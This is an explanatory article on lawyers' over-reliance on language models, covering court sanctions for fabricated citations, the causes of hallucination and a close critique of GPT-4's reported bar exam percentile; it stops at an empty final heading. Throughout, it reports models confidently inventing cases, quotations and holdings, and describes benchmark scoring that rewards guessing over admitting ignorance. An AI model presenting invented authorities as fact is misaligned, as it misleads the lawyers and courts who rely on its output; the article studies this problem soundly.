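# Lawyers' over-reliance on language models: the bar exam result, fabricated citations and sanctions

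## Why court filings must cite real cases and why language models invent them

In 2023, courts began to face the problem of lawyers relying too heavily on language models. These programs, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are trained on very large amounts of text and write by predicting likely next words. Lawyers use them for research and drafting, and those who check the output too little may file a fabricated citation, a reference to a judicial decision that does not exist. The first incident to draw wide attention in the US federal courts was *Mata v. Avianca*, in New York, a few months after OpenAI reported that its GPT-4 model had passed the bar exam, the test for a licence to practise law. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) counted over 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, some from lawyers and some from people representing themselves, and the yearly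 number was still rising. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) wrote for the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi that the problem "is getting worse—not better".

### Precedent and the parts of a citation

American courts make a good deal of law by deciding cases. A statute may require immigration judges to assess whether an asylum applicant is credible without specifying how much a small slip in the testimony should count. In *Bandari v. INS*, in 2000, a federal appeals court ruled that a minor inconsistency about where the persecution took place, in otherwise consistent testimony, is not enough reason to disbelieve the applicant. A lawyer whose client made a similar slip can now cite *Bandari*. Lawyers call a decision used this way precedent. A higher court's decision binds the courts below it, while one from another state or region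 can only persuade them. Even in a binding decision, courts must follow only the holding, which is the part that settles the dispute, and not a judge's passing remarks or a dissent.

A brief, the written argument that a lawyer files, consists largely of claims about earlier decisions. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, explained that federal appeals rules require a party to support each contention with citations to the authorities it relies on. The court also explained that a fabricated citation is not an authority. A judge tests a claim about precedent by reading the decision cited. If the decision does not exist, the judge has only the lawyer's word for what the law is. Establishing that a case does not exist also tends to take longer than reading a real one, because absence from one database proves little. It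 does not help the lawyer that a real case might have supported the same point, since finding that case was the lawyer's job.

A citation is what lets the judge find the decision. Here is a real one:

*Park v. Kim*, 91 F.4th 610, 615 (2d Cir. 2024)

Minhye Park sued David Dennis Kim, and the case is named after their surnames. "F.4th" is the reporter, the series of volumes in which the decision is printed. It stands for the *Federal Reporter*, fourth series, which covers the federal courts of appeals. The decision starts on page 610 of volume 91. The second page number, 615, is the pincite, the page with the cited passage. The brackets contain the court, the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (New York, Connecticut and Vermont), and the year. A reader can find the decision from the volume, reporter and first page, even if the names are misspelt. For decisions that aren't printed in a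 reporter, lawyers often use a number from a commercial database, such as "2019 WL 1396975", where WL stands for Westlaw.

Elrod cites page 615 of that decision, where the court referred Park's lawyer to a grievance panel because she had not inquired into whether her argument was valid. Her reply brief cited only two court decisions, and ChatGPT had invented one of them.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

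Under Rule 11(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs, files or later argues from a court paper certifies what they believe about it after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" (govinfo, 2022). Among other things, they certify that existing law supports the legal arguments, or that there is a serious case for changing the law, and that the factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will.

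The rule does not specify how much checking is enough. The committee that rewrote it in 1983 said that the new standard was stricter than the old good-faith standard, and that judges should ask what was reasonable at the time, considering factors such as how much time the signer had and whether the signer depended on another lawyer. People without a lawyer make the same promise, though judges may take their situation into account. The Second Circuit has since set a minimum for citations. Under *Park v. Kim* (2024), lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on and so confirm that they exist. A breach does not require bad faith. The court in *Gardner v. Combs* (2025), following its federal appeals court, stated that negligence is enough and that judges can punish lawyers for what they should have known.

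Lawyers also have a separate duty of candour to the court, which covers false statements. The American Bar Association's model rule, quoted in the ABA's *Candor in Context* (2016), forbids a lawyer to "knowingly" make a false statement of fact or law to a court, or to leave uncorrected the lawyer's own earlier false statement of material fact or law. Each state adopts its own version. On a natural reading, a lawyer who sincerely believed in an invented case did not break the first half of the rule by citing it. Some judges read the duty more broadly. The order in *Hill v. Workday* (2026) states that a lawyer cannot meet it without reading and understanding the authorities. Under official commentary on the D.C. Bar's site, lawyers may make assertions of their own in an affidavit or in open court only from knowledge or after reasonably diligent inquiry. The Ninth Circuit was more cautious,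 remarking in a footnote that unchecked use of tools known to be unreliable "could" count as knowing misquotation, but basing its finding on what the lawyers told the court afterwards. The second half of the rule more clearly requires a lawyer who learns that a cited case is fake to correct the record.

### How a model writes a citation with no case behind it

Researchers call false content that a model presents as fact a hallucination. A fabricated citation is one kind, and it takes several ingredients.

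The first reason models invent cases is the way they generate text. In the main phase of training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model gives high probability to the words that come next in its training text. To write, the model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, then the software selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A model working alone does not look anything up, and no step in this process checks whether the finished sentence is true.

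A language model can easily imitate citations because their format is so regular. ChatGPT gave Park's lawyer a case called "Matter of Bourguignon v. Coordinated Behavioral Health Servs., Inc.," cited as 114 A.D.3d 947 and attributed to the Third Department in 2014. Every part of the citation is plausible. The lawyer needed a New York decision about compensation for an injured worker, A.D.3d is the reporter for New York's Appellate Division, and the Third Department is the branch of that court that hears workers' compensation appeals. A model that has processed many citations has ample evidence about which reporter goes with which court and what sort of party appears in what sort of case. It can get all of that right and still cite a volume and page where no such decision appears.

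Language models invent citations because the link between a case and its page number follows no pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) distinguish what a model can generalise, such as spelling, from arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-source model, for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They do not discuss legal citations, but page numbers are similarly arbitrary. Nothing in the names Park and Kim indicates volume 91 or page 610. Unless the training text contained the citation often enough for the model to reproduce it, the model fills in something with the right format.

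How often is often enough? Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors for facts of this arbitrary kind. Take a training set of N examples, and let the singleton rate, sr, be the number of questions that it answers exactly once, divided by N. Then, with probability of at least 99%, the share of errors in the model's output satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

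Here |E_c| is the number of plausible wrong answers to question c (364 for a birthday), and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from real frequencies. The subtracted terms are usually small. With a billion training examples, the term containing N is about half a percentage point, and δ is also small after the first phase of training. This leaves roughly err ≥ sr, so if a fifth of birthdays appear only once in the training text, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to a method of Alan Turing's. When many items in a sample appear only once, there must be many more that the sample missed.

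Later judges cite a few landmark cases thousands of times and most cases hardly at all, so language models have seen little text about most decisions. Any one model therefore probably invents more citations on obscure points, where lawyers most want help, but this does not explain the differences between models. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models. The oldest cited mostly landmark cases, with a median of over 500 later citations each, while for the GPT-4o models of 2024 the median fell as low as 105. Yet early GPT-4o releases invented citations least often. A better model can evidently cite more obscure cases and still invent fewer citations.

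This would do little harm if the model answered "I don't know" when its probabilities were spread thinly over many candidates. Kalai and colleagues argue that this answer is discouraged by the second phase of training, in which developers turn the raw predictor into an assistant. Developers judge models by standard sets of test questions called benchmarks, most of which give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so a model tuned for the score will guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose that test-setters announce a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the deduction is nine points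 and the same guess scores −6 on average, so the model does better by abstaining.

Training on human preferences may also encourage models to invent cases. Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often favour a confident, fluent answer over a hedged one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds evidence that they favour answers that agree with them. This matters in legal research because a request usually assumes that a helpful case exists. Park's lawyer told the court that she turned to ChatGPT after spending considerable time looking for a decision to support a point she thought uncontroversial and finding none. It would have been useful for ChatGPT to tell her that there might be no such decision.

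Kalai and colleagues prove that any system fitted closely to the statistics of text will make errors of this kind, in whatever order it produces the words, so hallucination is not specific to word-by-word prediction. It is also avoidable in principle. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program which answers from a fixed database and otherwise declines would never hallucinate. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the correct answer on every possible input, but a model that said "I don't know" would presumably fail that test as well, and lawyers need much less than that. The database program would be of little use for drafting a brief, however, and most of the practical difficulty is in making a system that is useful for such work without hallucinating.

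### What retrieval changes and what it leaves

Legal publishers have moved part of the way towards that database with retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches a collection of real decisions for passages that match the lawyer's question, adds them to the model's input, and has the model write from them. The model can then copy a case's name, volume and page from the retrieved text instead of producing them from its training. This deals directly with the birthday problem, so wholly invented cases should become rarer.

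The newer tools still write by predicting text, though. The search can return the wrong decision, and the model can misstate the right one. The Ninth Circuit, drawing on a study by Magesh and colleagues, says these tools usually fail in three ways. They get holdings wrong, present an argument that the court rejected as the court's own view, and rank a lower court's ruling above a higher one's. In that study's 2024 tests, specialist tools from the two largest legal publishers gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. Vendors can still advertise "hallucination-free" citations if they count only invented cases as hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues call that definition irrational, since a tool that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, would meet it.

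Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give an example of a wrong answer that cites a real and relevant rule. Someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. A tool says yes and cites the federal rule that sets a 30-day limit, but the next paragraph of that rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. This mistake would only make the user rush unnecessarily. If the tool had said 60 days when the limit was 30, a user who filed after day 30 would lose the appeal.

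Models also make errors when they are given the whole decision. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested whether models given complete opinions of New York's highest court could tell if each of 3,396 short claims was supported, refuted or not addressed. The strongest models were right up to 97% of the time. Their remaining errors included marking unsupported claims as supported, and models found missing support harder to spot than outright contradiction. Accuracy fell most on claims that added a plausible precedent the opinion never mentions. A model wrote the claims for the test, so the 97% figure is weak evidence of how a tool would do on a real brief, but the type of error fits what judges now report. Elrod observes that the problem often takes the form of false quotations and statements of law credited to real cases. The brief before that court contained 16 invented quotations,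 15 attributed to real decisions and one to the opponent's brief.

### Five kinds of citation error

Liu and colleagues sort citation errors into five kinds. The examples below come from court filings, except the pincite, which the researchers altered to build a test set.

| Kind of error | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | "Eduardo v. Garland, 28 F.4th 742 (9th Cir. 2022)", which one lawyer cited in two separate appeals | Ninth Circuit |
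| Mismatched name | "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs., 2019 WL 1396975"; that number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Liu and colleagues |
| Wrong pincite | "830 F.3d at 511" where the passage is on page 514 | Liu and colleagues |
| Altered quotation | *Bandari* quoted as being about a "failure to remember non-material details", words it does not contain | Ninth Circuit |
| Misrepresented holding | *Lewis v. Brown & Root* cited as reversing a penalty on a lawyer; the court had affirmed it | Elrod |

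Some citation errors take more effort to catch than others. A reader with access to a good database can look up a citation and find in a minute or two that the case is invented or the name doesn't match. Catching a wrong pincite (the specific page cited) or an altered quotation requires turning to the page, and catching a misrepresented holding requires reading the decision and thinking about it.

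A single citation can contain several errors. The brief cites page 1167 of *Bandari*, but the closest real sentence is on page 1166. The brief also changes the wording in a way that changes the law. The court wrote about a minor inconsistency over a location, while the brief's version covers forgotten details in general and would apply to many more applicants. The altered sentence still ends with the court's exact words, "cannot form the basis of an adverse credibility finding", so a lawyer who half remembered the case might well have missed the errors.

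People also make citation errors without software. Liu and colleagues' checking program found more than ten in appeal briefs written between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the order in *Hill v. Workday* (2025) cites a 1988 decision that upheld penalties for, among other things, citing rules of law that did not exist. Even Elrod's order about fabricated citations cites page 151 of a decision that begins on page 443, presumably a typo for 451. A wrong page number alone is therefore weak evidence of how someone wrote a brief. The Ninth Circuit likewise declined to treat every typographical error as a breach. It did treat the citation to "Eduardo v. Garland" as one, because the nearest real case had a different name, volume and page, and no plausible typo would turn one citation into the other.

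### What over-reliance means

Over-reliance means accepting a tool's output with less checking than its error rate and the stakes require. The stakes are high in a court filing because a mistake can make the client lose the case, and it wastes the time of the judge and the other side even if the client wins.

Lawyers can use a model without over-relying on it. The Ninth Circuit said it was not punishing the lawyers before it for using AI, and that a breach occurs when a lawyer signs and files a paper, not during research or drafting. The court in *Mata v. Avianca* had already said that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool. Even a lawyer who has a model draft every paragraph is not over-relying on it if the lawyer then reads every case it cites and corrects the draft.

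Carelessness is a wider category than over-reliance on a language model, and a lawyer can be careless without using one. In the Ninth Circuit's case, unlicensed law graduates wrote the briefs, and the lawyers admitted that they did not normally vet the citations. They also said that they had banned AI in the firm. If that is true, the graduates over-relied on a model, and the lawyer who signed was careless about the graduates' work. The court held that this difference does not affect the duty to check. A lawyer can also over-rely on a model without being careless in the everyday sense. Someone who confirms only that each case exists and is roughly on topic has done some honest work, but has looked only for the errors that retrieval already makes rarer. The Ninth Circuit explicitly says that such a check is not enough.

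A lawyer can over-rely on a model without deceiving anybody, because deceit requires knowing that a statement is false. When lawyers do deceive the court, it is usually about how the mistake happened. At the hearing, one of the lawyers told the judges three times that AI "was not used", then conceded minutes later that it was possible. The court found that this denial broke the duty of candour, as did the earlier claim that the invented cases were typographical errors.

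By definition, over-reliance depends on a tool's error rate, so as tools improve, less checking should be enough to avoid it. But the Second and Ninth Circuits require lawyers to read what their briefs cite, however good the tool, even though Rule 11's phrase "reasonable under the circumstances" might seem to allow less checking with a better one. A lawyer who skipped the reading because a tool was near-perfect would break that requirement, even if the tool's low error rate justified the trust.

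## What GPT-4's bar exam score does and does not show

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and announced that it had scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, as Fortune (2023) reported that day. Lawyers need some idea of how often a tool is wrong to decide how far to check it, and this was the most widely publicised number at the time that seemed relevant. There is good evidence that GPT-4 passed, but the "top 10%" figure is poorly supported because it compares GPT-4 with a group made up largely of people who had already failed once. Even a pass is weak evidence about whether a brief drafted with GPT-4 would cite real cases.

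### How the researchers tested GPT-4

Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the Uniform Bar Exam, a two-day test that the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes and most US states use. They reported the model's score in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, a paper that first circulated in March 2023.

| Part | Task | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Exam | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 200 |
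| Multistate Essay Exam | Six short essays | 3 hours | 120 |
| Multistate Performance Test | Two practical tasks, such as a memo, using a packet of facts and law | 3 hours | 80 |

Each state sets its own pass mark, from 260 to 273 points out of 400. New York's is 266, and the most common is 270. A strong result on one part can make up for a weak one on another.

For the multiple-choice part, Katz and colleagues used an official practice exam, and OpenAI checked that GPT-4's training data did not contain the questions. The researchers sent the questions one at a time, told the model to answer as if it were taking the bar exam, and had it rank its three best options. In half the runs they also asked for a justification and a legal authority. They varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and ran every combination three times. GPT-4 averaged 75.7%, compared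 with 68% for people on NCBE's practice platform and 49.2% for an early version of ChatGPT. It did best on contracts (88.1%) and worst on civil procedure (61.1%), the rules for conducting a lawsuit. Civil procedure is also the hardest subject for people.

The written questions came from the July 2022 exam. Each essay question describes a situation and then asks several things about it. GPT-4 gave more detailed answers when it received one subquestion at a time, so Katz and colleagues split the questions up and lightly reworded each part as a full sentence. They also split the performance tasks and moved the instructions to the end. A human candidate gets everything at once and has to decide how to divide the time. These changes probably helped GPT-4, although a lawyer using a model at work can break up a task in the same way.

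A tenured law professor and a lawyer licensed in several jurisdictions, who co-wrote the paper, read GPT-4's answers together and agreed on grades. Most states mark each answer out of six and treat four as a pass. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on both the essays and the performance tasks. Its worst answers included one on who gets the assets of an invalid trust and one on the Rule Against Perpetuities, a limit on gifts of property that take effect far in the future, which many law students also get wrong.

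GPT-4's section scores add up to 297 points (157 + 84 + 56), compared with 213 for ChatGPT. OpenAI reported 298 for GPT-4, including 158 from multiple choice.

Two of the paper's four authors had a commercial interest in the result. Katz and colleagues list Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo as affiliated with Casetext, a legal AI company. According to LawSites (2023), a legal technology news site, Arredondo was its co-founder and chief innovation officer, and Casetext had recently launched CoCounsel, an AI legal assistant that it now confirmed was running on GPT-4. Above the Law (2023), a legal news site, reported that Casetext announced the exam result. This conflict of interest doesn't make the score wrong, and there is little room for bias on the multiple-choice half, where software marks the answers against a key. It matters more for the written half, which the authors graded using their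 own judgement.

### Where the "top 10%" came from

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the score as 298 out of 400 and the percentile as "~90th". For GPT-3.5, the earlier model behind ChatGPT, it gives 213 and "~10th". A percentile is the share of test takers who scored lower, so it depends on which test takers are counted.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out which test-takers GPT-4 was compared with. The technical report attributes the percentiles for exams like this one to official score distributions, but none of the sources it lists covers the Uniform Bar Exam. NCBE doesn't publish percentiles for this exam, so there is no official distribution to use. The closest source Martínez found was a footnote in an early draft of the Katz paper. The footnote cited a chart "generally available online" and put GPT-4's score at "approaching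 the 90th percentile of test-takers".

The best-known charts of that kind come from Illinois, which published percentiles for its own, similar exam until it adopted the Uniform Bar Exam in July 2019. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile, which fits the footnote because GPT-4 scored two or three points below 300. On the latest July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

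The two charts differ because different people sit the exam in February. Most candidates graduate in time for the July exam, and those who fail retake it in February. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeating the exam. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Nationally, the mean multiple-choice score was also lower in February 2026, at 131.2 (NCBE, 2026), than in July 2026, at 140.7 (later NCBE announcement, 2026).

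So the "top 10%" figure compared GPT-4 with an unusually weak group of test-takers. The claim also became stronger as it was repeated, from "approaching the 90th percentile" in a footnote to "~90th" in OpenAI's table and "the top 10%" in its text. OpenAI described its percentiles as conservative, at the lower end of the plausible range, but this one was near the top of that range.

### What the percentile becomes against other groups

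Martínez recalculated the percentile against three stronger groups. The table adds his February figures for comparison.

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

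July is a fairer comparison than February, but nearly a quarter of July candidates nationally are also repeating the exam. Counting only first-time candidates avoids including the same weak candidates twice. A comparison between GPT-4 and lawyers should include only people who passed, as the last row does. Among them, GPT-4 scored a little below the middle overall and close to the bottom on written work.

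The February and July rows come from the Illinois charts. There was no chart for the other two, so Martínez estimated a distribution. The calculation is short enough to do by hand.

First-timers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Examiners scale the written half to about the same mean and spread, so the mean total is 287.6. Martínez assumed that totals follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and calculated the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and first-time pass rate. The percentiles in his tables imply a standard deviation of about 34 to 35. For example, he puts a score of 300, which is 12.4 points above the mean, at the 64th percentile of first-timers. In a normal distribution, the 64th percentile is 0.36 standard deviations above the mean, so one standard deviation is 12.4 divided by 0.36, or a little over 34 points.

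With a standard deviation of 35, GPT-4's distance above the mean is

$$z = \frac{298 - 287.6}{35} \approx 0.30$$

About 61.7% of a normal distribution falls below that point, which gives the 62nd percentile among first-timers.

To compare GPT-4 only with people who passed, remove everyone below 270. That mark is 17.6 points under the mean, or 0.50 standard deviations, and about 30.7% of first-timers fall short of it. GPT-4's percentile among the rest is the share who passed with a lower score than GPT-4, divided by the share who passed:

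$$\frac{0.617 - 0.307}{1 - 0.307} \approx 0.45$$

Martínez's abstract and discussion give this last figure as about the 48th percentile, while his results section and main table give the 45th. The 45th is the better figure because his method yields it for a score of 298. The method yields the 48th for a score of 300, which is listed in his table of round scores, so he may have read the figure off the nearest row. The 48th may instead have survived from an earlier version of the paper, which estimated the standard deviation differently. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), which trains small models on bar questions, cites the 45th, and others cite the 48th.

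That three-point difference is unimportant. Scores cluster near the middle, so a small change in score moves the percentile a lot. Going from 290 to 300 takes a candidate from the 31st percentile of those who passed to the 48th. An estimate that assumes a bell curve and relies on one state's pass rate could easily be off by a few percentile points.

The 15th-percentile figure for written work needs more caution. GPT-4's written score was 140, against a mean of 143.8, and about 41.5% of first-timers would score lower. To estimate its rank among those who passed, Martínez removed everyone who scored under 135 on the written half, about 31% of the total, as if they had all failed the exam. That leaves (0.415 − 0.310) / 0.690, or about 15%. He concedes that this assumption is implausible. Some people pass with weak essays and strong multiple-choice answers, and leaving them out makes GPT-4 look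 worse, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher. It would still be low, because GPT-4's written work was below average even among all first-timers, including those who failed.

### Which parts of the score held up

All of these percentiles depend on the score of 298 being correct. Martínez also checked the score itself. For the multiple-choice half, he ran the questions 50 times under slightly more varied settings and got 75.6%, nearly the same as the original 75.7%.

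He also found that GPT-4's score depends on the prompt. With the bare instruction "Please answer the following question", it got 70.9%. With a longer instruction that included sample questions and worked answers, it got 79.5%. Among people who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles on this half of the exam. A lawyer who types a quick question probably gets performance closer to the lower score.

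The score on the written half is harder to confirm because it depends on who grades the answers and how. Martínez found three departures from official practice. Official graders use a detailed point sheet for each question, whereas Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with sample answers that Maryland publishes from successful candidates. Nobody outside the Maryland board knows what grades those samples received, so it isn't clear what grade an answer of similar quality should get. The two authors who graded the answers also had no reported training in grading bar exams. Finally, official graders first mark a common set of 30 essays, without knowing who wrote them, until their grades agree, whereas the two authors knew they were grading GPT-4.

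Research on law graders suggests that this could matter a good deal. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of ways to grade legal writing, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The average of all their grades had a reliability of 0.96, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but a single professor's grade had a reliability of only 0.58. In a German study, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 exam scripts using a model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. Nagl also reports that grades rise with length and legal jargon, both of which language models produce easily.

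Katz and colleagues debated each grade and tried to err on the strict side. They also sent samples to other lawyers without saying where the samples came from, and those lawyers gave the same grades or higher ones. This is some evidence against favouritism. But the other lawyers presumably had no point sheet or common training either, so their agreement doesn't show that official graders would have given a 4.2.

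Converting grades into points is a further difficulty. GPT-4's 84 points for essays and 56 for performance tasks are each exactly 70% of the points available, the same proportion as a grade of 4.2 out of 6. In a real exam, the examiners scale written grades to match the distribution of multiple-choice scores, so the points for a 4.2 depend on how everyone else did. With that scaling, GPT-4's written score could be higher or lower than 140.

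None of this is likely to turn the pass into a fail. GPT-4 scored 298, which is 28 points above the most common pass mark. Its true total would be below 270 only if its written answers were graded more than 0.8 too high on average on the six-point scale, getting 4.2 when they deserved less than 3.4. Martínez agrees that the grades would have to be wildly wrong. The percentile on written work is much more sensitive to small changes in the grades. Martínez estimates that taking nine points off the written score, less than 0.3 on the six-point scale, would put GPT-4 at the 24th percentile of first-timers and below the 5th of those who passed.

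### Why the authors thought the result mattered

Katz and colleagues based their case mainly on how quickly models had improved, rather than on the percentile. On the multiple-choice part, where guessing would get 25%, the GPT-3 model of 2020 got 34.2%. In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022) reported a score of 50.3% for GPT-3.5 with the best settings tried, and predicted that a model would soon pass this part. One did about three months later. Some researchers had argued that language models could imitate grammar but could not reason about complicated meanings, and legal language is a hard test of whether they can. Katz and colleagues used simple prompts and no outside tools, so they saw their score as a lower limit on what GPT-4 could do.

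They also argued that many people who need legal help cannot get it, and that a cheap tool that handles legal text well might let lawyers serve more of them. Katz called the technology a "force multiplier".

This is a reasonable case, and later models have borne out its prediction about exams. But some claims about the result went well beyond it. Katz's university, Illinois Tech, announced in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) that the result proved an AI program could perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans". The paper itself is more careful. It warns that GPT-4 may still "hallucinate sources", the warning that mattered most for court filings, and recommends that people stay involved in any application.

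### Why a pass is weak evidence about legal work

Even if official graders had marked every essay and the score were exactly right, it would be poor evidence of how GPT-4 performs in legal practice, and even poorer evidence of whether its citations are real.

The exam covers general principles, not the law of any particular state. A practising lawyer needs the rule that applies in a specific court, including recent decisions and local exceptions. Models have the least training text on these less-cited decisions (see Section 1).

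The exam questions also supply part of the legal analysis. Barros, Moore and Barros-King, in *Rethinking Generative AI's Performance on the Bar Exam* (2025), compared bar questions with questions from a first-year property course. One course question describes a landowner, Beth, who sells a plot to Carl under a deed that reserves a driveway across it for a neighbour, Abe. In most states, a seller cannot reserve a right like this for someone outside the sale. When asked to discuss the legal issues, GPT-4 listed general points about driveways and deeds but missed this rule, and it missed the rule again when asked whether the arrangement was valid. It stated the rule correctly only after the researchers named it, and then misapplied it and reached the wrong conclusion.

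Bar questions rarely require this kind of issue spotting. The July 2022 essay question on evidence, which GPT-4 answered well, lists three numbered objections and names the legal problem in each: improper expert testimony, inadmissible character evidence and irrelevance. In the multiple-choice part, the options include reasons, such as "No, because the defendant waived the challenge". Barros and colleagues suspect that these reasons help a model find the relevant law. GPT-4 correctly answered 79.7% of the property questions on the bar exam and 55% of their 98 course questions.

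That comparison is imperfect because the course questions may simply be harder. Barros and colleagues also looked closely at only three essay problems, all from one course, and are cautious about generalizing. Still, the essay experiment held the facts constant and changed only the instruction, and GPT-4's answers improved markedly when the instruction named the issue, which clients don't usually do.

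The exam also leaves out legal research. The performance test is the part most like a lawyer's job, but candidates get a packet containing all the statutes and cases they need. Franklin and Columbia, the states in the July 2022 family law problem, are fictional, and the instructions tell candidates not to assume that familiar-looking cases are the ones they have read before. Katz and colleagues had expected GPT-4 to bring in outside law and were surprised at how well it kept to the packet. This is good evidence for using these tools to draft from authorities that a lawyer has already found, a task that resembles retrieval-augmented generation with a perfect search step. It is not evidence of how the model performs when a lawyer asks it to find the authorities itself.

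The scoring also gives no reason to avoid making things up. In half of the multiple-choice runs, the researchers asked GPT-4 to cite an authority for its answer, but the marking software checked only which option it chose, so GPT-4 could have invented every citation and still got full marks. A wrong guess scores no lower than a blank, as on the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

The exam can work this way because its designers had people in mind. Candidates who don't remember a case rarely make up a plausible volume and page number for it, so there is little need to test for this. A model can know enough law to pass and still make up citations. The exam also allows more errors than a brief does. GPT-4 comfortably beat the average candidate despite missing about 49 of the 200 multiple-choice questions, but it would be disastrous for a quarter of the citations in a brief to be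 wrong.

Percentiles above the pass mark mean less for this exam than for most others. Martínez points out that candidates have little professional reason to aim higher than a pass, whereas admissions test scores determine where people can study. A lawyer at the 45th percentile may just have stopped revising earlier than one at the 80th.

### How later models do on the exam

Some of these objections apply less to newer models. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Barros and colleagues tested it on the same property questions. It got 94% of the multiple-choice questions right and identified the issue in all three essay problems without help. It still made mistakes, though. On a second attempt at one of the problems, GPT-5 wrote that a woman owned two plots and had sold one, then concluded that she owned none.

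Leading models now get about 90% of the bar exam's own multiple-choice questions right. In March 2026, Descrybe (2026), a company that sells a legal AI system, tested three general-purpose models on what appears to be the same official practice exam that Katz and colleagues used. ChatGPT 5.2 got 93.5%, Gemini 3 Pro 92% and Claude Opus 4.5 88.5%. Descrybe's own product got all 200 questions right. The questions have been on sale for years, and Descrybe concedes that any of the systems, including its own, may have been trained on them. The three general-purpose models gave 52 wrong answers in total, and 49 of those showed no sign of doubt, so a confident tone was almost useless for deciding which answers to check.

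Descrybe also concludes that comparing several models is not a reliable way to catch errors, but its figures are at least partly evidence against this. Of the 40 questions that at least one model missed, all three missed only one. The models disagreed on the other 39, so a user who compared their answers would have known that something needed checking, though not which model was right.

Models with nearly the same exam score can differ widely on other tasks, so higher exam scores have not settled how well models do legal work. In *Thomson*, a report from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters on its own new model, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) ran several systems on a range of legal tests. The table shows three of these tests. The second is a set of longer assignments from the legal AI company Harvey, in which a model works through a task step by step with software tools. The third is a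 set of hard professional problems that experts wrote and graders mark against a detailed rubric.

| Model | Bar exam, multiple choice | Harvey's legal assignments | Hard professional problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.9% | 55.5% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.7% | 86.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.6% | 76.1% | 31.3% |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 90.8% | 85.7% | 31.6% |

The model with the best exam score did worst on Harvey's assignments, by more than 20 points. Part of that gap may reflect how well it handles the tools rather than how well it knows the law. The reversed order is also weak evidence, since it comes from only four models with similar exam scores. But similar scores also make it harder to choose a tool. Chen and colleagues observe that once models cluster near the top of a public test, small differences between them stop meaning much.

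Models' performance on the essay half of the exam is still less certain. In a Thai study, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (May 2026), eight models answered three bar exam essay questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20 out of 30 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16, while the other five fell short of the usual pass mark of 15. (The paper counts only two passes, which doesn't fit the score it reports for GPT-5.4 Pro.) Of 42 students, 15 passed. Thai law presumably makes up less of models' training data than American law, so these results are a poor guide to how the same models would do on American essays. They do show that a strong model can fall well short of a perfect score on a bar exam in a less familiar legal system.

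Total scores can also hide a weakness in case law. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a small open model for Japanese law that searches legal texts before answering. On two years of Japan's bar exam, it earned 87% of the points in civil law but 49% in constitutional law, where the questions depend more on court decisions and less on statutes. Most of the other models in that study were also weakest in constitutional law. In the original American test, GPT-4 did worse than the average candidate in only two subjects, one of which was constitutional law.

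GPT-4's score will soon be harder to compare with others because NCBE is replacing the exam with the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination. Ten jurisdictions that had used the old exam gave the new one in July 2026, and the rest are due to follow over the next two years.

### Did the score lead lawyers to use language models?

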